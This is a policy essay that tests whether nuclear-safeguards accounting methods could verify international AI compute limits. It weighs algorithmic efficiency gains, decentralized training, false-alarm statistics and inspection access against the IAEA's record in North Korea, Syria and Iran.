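Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually rest on an analogy. Plutonium and enriched uranium are the hard-to-get ingredients of a bomb, and computing power is the hard-to-get ingredient of an advanced AI model, so the methods that keep track of one should work for the other. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call compute the component "most analogous to uranium", though they doubt that inspectors could monitor it in the same way. The statistics carry over only if six things are true:

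1. What inspectors count is conserved, so nobody can copy it.
2. Inspectors can measure it independently, with an error of known size.
3. The opening stock is complete.
4. A fixed quantity marks the danger.
5. Inspectors can detect a diversion before the diverter can misuse the material.
6. Inspectors can resolve an alarm, by confirming a diversion or finding an innocent cause.

Chips and chip-hours are conserved, but model weights are not. Inspectors can count chips almost exactly, but their estimate of a large site's training compute can be off by several times the size of a forbidden run. The opening inventory would be incomplete because hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner. Ten thousand missing H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, so inspectors would need nearly continuous monitoring to detect the loss before the run ended. The premises that there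 is a fixed quantity to detect and that alarms can be resolved need more argument.

### A danger line that moves

The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium dates from 1977. Some critics want to cut it to 1 kg, but they still want a fixed threshold. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics and the builder's skill, and neither changes much from one year to the next.

A FLOP limit is a stand-in for a limit on what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also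 published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, gives a median of 16 and a subjectively weighted average of 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

The table shows how the compute needed to train a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would change over three years. The last column assumes 20 million declared chips and a 90 per cent chance of finding a missing chip before the training run ends.

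| Yearly fall | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Chip checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 570,000 |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.5 months | 4.6 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 weeks | 15 million |
| 10 times | 10^21 FLOP | 44 hours | 220 million |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 12 minutes | 49 billion |

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector, even a threefold yearly fall would require 15,000 inspectors by the third year. In the last two rows, a single missing chip is enough for a violation, so sampling no longer makes sense. For plutonium, a tenfold yearly fall would shrink the significant quantity from 8 kg to 8 g in three years.

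Chips are getting cheaper as well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar has bought 49 per cent more chip performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the same money would buy 3.3 times as much compute after three years. If the compute needed for the run also fell tenfold each year, the cost of the run would drop by a factor of about 3,300 over those three years.

Estimates of the yearly fall are uncertain, and those that Ho collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon score too high on each benchmark for anyone to use it to track the fall for long. Ho concedes that a critic's objection to one of his papers could mean the true growth rate is up to nine times slower than he calculated.

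There is also reason to expect an agreement to slow the fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from using more compute, because some inventions help large models more than small ones. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a figure of more than 20,000 times. If training runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would largely stop too.

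This is encouraging for a treaty, but the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks better training data accounts for much of the rest, including data that stronger models generate. DistilBERT, an early small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. A treaty that left existing models in use would still allow developers to train new models from them. Catching up with today's best models would probably keep taking less compute, even if surpassing them did not.

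In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn challenge the idea that there is a danger line. They argue that even a crude first nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines and electricity did. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

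Nothing special happens at 10^24 FLOP or at 8 kg of plutonium, since a state with 7 kg might well have enough for a bomb. Inspectors can still work with a threshold that is partly a convention, provided it stays in place long enough for them to plan their samples around it.

### Training over slow connections

Large training runs have usually needed thousands of chips in one place, with very fast links between them, and limits on unmonitored clusters depend on this. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained together over ordinary internet connections, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

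Each participant kept a full copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps. The participant then calculated how the weights had changed, kept only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded them to 2 bits and uploaded them. This made the data more than 146 times smaller. The participants averaged everyone's changes, updated their copies and repeated the process. The final model performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text, although differences in the training data make the comparison imperfect.

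Participants were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 20 H100-equivalents. That is just above the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. If slow links did not reduce efficiency, ten clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. If training efficiency then tripled every year for three years, the same clusters could train an equally capable model in a week.

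Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralized training is growing about 20-fold a year, but predicts that its developers are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. This is less reassuring for a strict treaty than for a lenient one, because a run could break a strict limit and still be far smaller than the leading companies' runs. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, was trained with about 40 times the compute allowed by the 10^24 FLOP limit.

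Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would help because each participant has to hold the whole model. He also suggests lowering the number of chips allowed, having internet providers look for telltale traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He accepts that a smaller cluster limit would make tracking more intrusive, and that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

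### What it costs to revise the limit

The natural reply is that governments can lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose chips with built-in rules that an agreed group of governments could update like phone software.

Governments would need to lower the limit every seven or eight months to keep it within a factor of two of the dangerous level if compute needs fell threefold a year, and every three or four months if they fell tenfold. The IAEA's members have not agreed on a new figure for plutonium in almost 50 years. Governments could instead set a lower limit at the start, but for it to last three years at the tenfold rate, it would have to be 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin.

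Lowering the limit does not reduce measurement error. At the example site with 100,000 chips and a 5 per cent error, the smallest run that a monthly balance can reliably detect is 17 times the limit. If the limit were cut tenfold, that run would be 170 times the new limit.

Earlier inspections would lose much of their value too. Suppose inspectors had re-run enough of a company's declared work for a 95 per cent chance of exposing falsifications that hid 10^24 FLOP. If the limit then fell to 10^23 FLOP, the same sample would have had only a 26 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run of that size. For 10^22 FLOP, the chance would have been 3 per cent. To confirm that past work met the new limit, inspectors would have to re-examine it, and the company might no longer have the records.

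Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes AI generally more capable. He thinks some such restriction is probably necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. Few people can push the field forward, and inspectors could keep track of them and interview them regularly, so a government might struggle to recruit them in secret. But inspectors can't draw up a material balance for ideas, and watching researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

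Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, the search for hidden sites fails first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Chips in monitored buildings are easier to handle, since inspectors watch each one and can have the power cut as a last resort.

### What one alarm proves

Suppose an agreement covers 300 sites, each with a monthly compute balance and a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. If nobody cheats, inspectors can expect

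300 × 12 × 0.05 = 180 false alarms a year

If the errors are independent from month to month, about 138 of the 300 sites will come under suspicion at least once. If each investigation takes one team two weeks, the investigations will occupy seven or eight teams full time.

As with thefts of plutonium, an alarm proves less when cheating is rare. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of a diversion after an alarm = odds before × detection probability ÷ false-alarm probability

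Suppose one of the year's 3,600 balances includes a real diversion, large enough for a 95 per cent chance of detection. The odds that any given balance is that one are 1 to 3,599. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, to about 1 to 189. The chance that the alarm is real is therefore about 0.5 per cent.

The result depends on the alarm threshold:

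| False-alarm probability | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the diversion | Chance an alarm is real, one diversion a year | Chance an alarm is real, ten diversions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 36 | 83% | 2% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 58% | 14% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 33% | 48% | 90% |

Nobody knows how many diversions to expect, and rival governments would disagree about the number. With the 5 per cent threshold, an American official who believed that one Chinese site in ten was cheating in any given month would put the chance of guilt after an alarm at 68 per cent. A Chinese official who thought the figure was one in 3,600 would put it at 0.5 per cent, and both would have applied the rule correctly. A government that really was cheating could also point to the many earlier alarms that had not led to a finding of cheating.

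More evidence helps if it is independent. A second test with the same error rates would multiply the odds of guilt by 19 again, so alarms on both would raise the chance of guilt from 0.5 to 9 per cent. An alarm on a third would raise it to 66 per cent. This is a good statistical reason for the layered verification that Harack and colleagues recommend, in which each method makes up for the weaknesses of others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese.

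Closing the same balance again a month later is a poor second test, because inspectors who have misjudged a site's utilisation will probably misjudge it again. A power meter or an interview with a technician is more likely to fail for different reasons. According to Krawec, the IAEA similarly compares what a state reports with inspection results and with outside information such as satellite images and trade data.

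### When a state does not cooperate

The IAEA does not treat an alarm as proof of diversion. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023), which also aims for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent or less, warns against using its detector as the sole indicator of diversion and notes that a 30-day goal leaves time for further inspections. If explanations, repeat measurements and extra access do not settle the matter, the agency can request a special inspection of places its inspectors do not normally visit. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of a diversion, so a state that stays silent can still be reported.

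North Korea was an early test of this procedure. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 g, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected held waste from the work. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. The board reported it to the Security Council in April, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

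In 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in 2008, and then refused to let them return. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the council took no action. An article in Lawfare looks at how the IAEA and the international chemical-weapons inspectorate responded to challenges in Iran, Syria and Russia, and argues that anyone proposing an IAEA for AI has to account for such difficulties.

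In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's uranium, yet "bombs are still falling". Inspectors could not say whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about it. He expects AI to have similar "last mile" problems, such as whether a company has quietly disabled a safety feature that was slowing down its research. He still supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material.

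Inspectors in North Korea could ask for physical evidence. Reprocessing leaves waste whose composition shows when and how often it took place, and a government cannot easily alter that evidence. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no such residue. After a compute alarm, inspectors would depend heavily on the company's records unless they had already installed their own instruments.

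### Investigating without seeing trade secrets

Those records include training code, data and saved copies of the weights, which are what a rival would most like to have. Harack and colleagues suggest using a data centre that both sides have verified, much like the jointly secured cluster that Baker and colleagues propose for re-runs. To resolve an alarm, the company could load its encrypted records there, and a program that both governments had approved could repeat the disputed piece of training. The program would output only a yes or no, so even 180 answers a year would reveal at most 180 bits, about as much as 22 characters of text.

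Re-runs cannot expose work that the company left out of its records, so inspectors would also have to ask about unexplained chip-hours. Depending on the company's answers, they might then need to look around the building.

Special chips could make some investigations unnecessary by blocking forbidden work. In the design that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour, a secure processor checks locally that the rules are followed and keeps the details confidential. Older chips without this processor would still need inspectors. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it obeyed a rule without revealing anything else, but these still require too much computation for most AI work.

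Access could also depend on how serious the suspicion was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for outside auditors of AI companies, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. An agreement could use light checks for most of the 180 alarms and reserve the most intrusive checks for sites where several independent tests had raised suspicion.

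AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), by Choussat and Khoja, proposes giving up on secrecy and letting American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and computing logs. The article argues that this would change less than it seems, because staff move between companies, and governments can steal the secrets anyway.

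Open access would make alarms much easier to resolve, and it requires no new technology. But a government that suspects some theft may still object to handing over everything. Open access would also spread the most efficient training methods. The compute needed for a dangerous model would then fall faster for everyone who learned them, and the compute limit would need lowering more often.

### Copying the nuclear model or borrowing its tools

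In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker finds reason for qualified optimism in the record of treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. Earlier and weaker systems failed, most notably by missing undeclared facilities.

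Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strong systems, so the record is short. If there were three attempts and inspectors detected all of them, the true detection probability could still be as low as 37 per cent, because a system with that probability would have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all three. The record would also omit any attempt that nobody noticed.

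Baker's optimism also depends on conditions. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they could expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. He considers only training that needs industrial quantities of chips, and his calculations assume that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. His optimism is therefore much more plausible for a limit of 10^27 FLOP than for one of 10^24 FLOP.

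Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model more broadly. They describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works because outsiders cannot get plutonium or enriched uranium without its members. They think chips cannot be controlled this way for long, because people smuggle them and Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones. They would rather build on standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

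This objection is strong against any plan for keeping chips away from countries that want them, but weaker against counting chips in countries that have agreed to be inspected. IAEA accountancy at Rokkasho did not depend on Japan being unable to make plutonium. If China made all its own chips, inspectors could still read the serial numbers, provided the government let them into the factories and data centres.

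Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, questions whether governments would let inspectors in. States accepted nuclear safeguards because they agreed on the threat, and in 2023 nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Concern has grown since then. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a petition by employees does not establish the agreement among states that Stewart considers necessary.

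Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She objects that critics usually dismiss the idea by looking only at whole organisations, so she rates the agency's tools one at a time. She considers a public database highly feasible, and it would not depend on a fixed danger threshold. She gives a low rating to hardware inventories, which would feed a full material balance, and that balance depends on all six premises.

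Harack and colleagues are more ambitious. They think governments cannot yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume that efficiency will improve quickly and that companies will be able to train large models across many small sites, so their plans cover small data centres as well as large ones. Covering small sites would be necessary because, if efficiency improved tenfold each year for five years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^19, which a single H100 could do in about seven hours.
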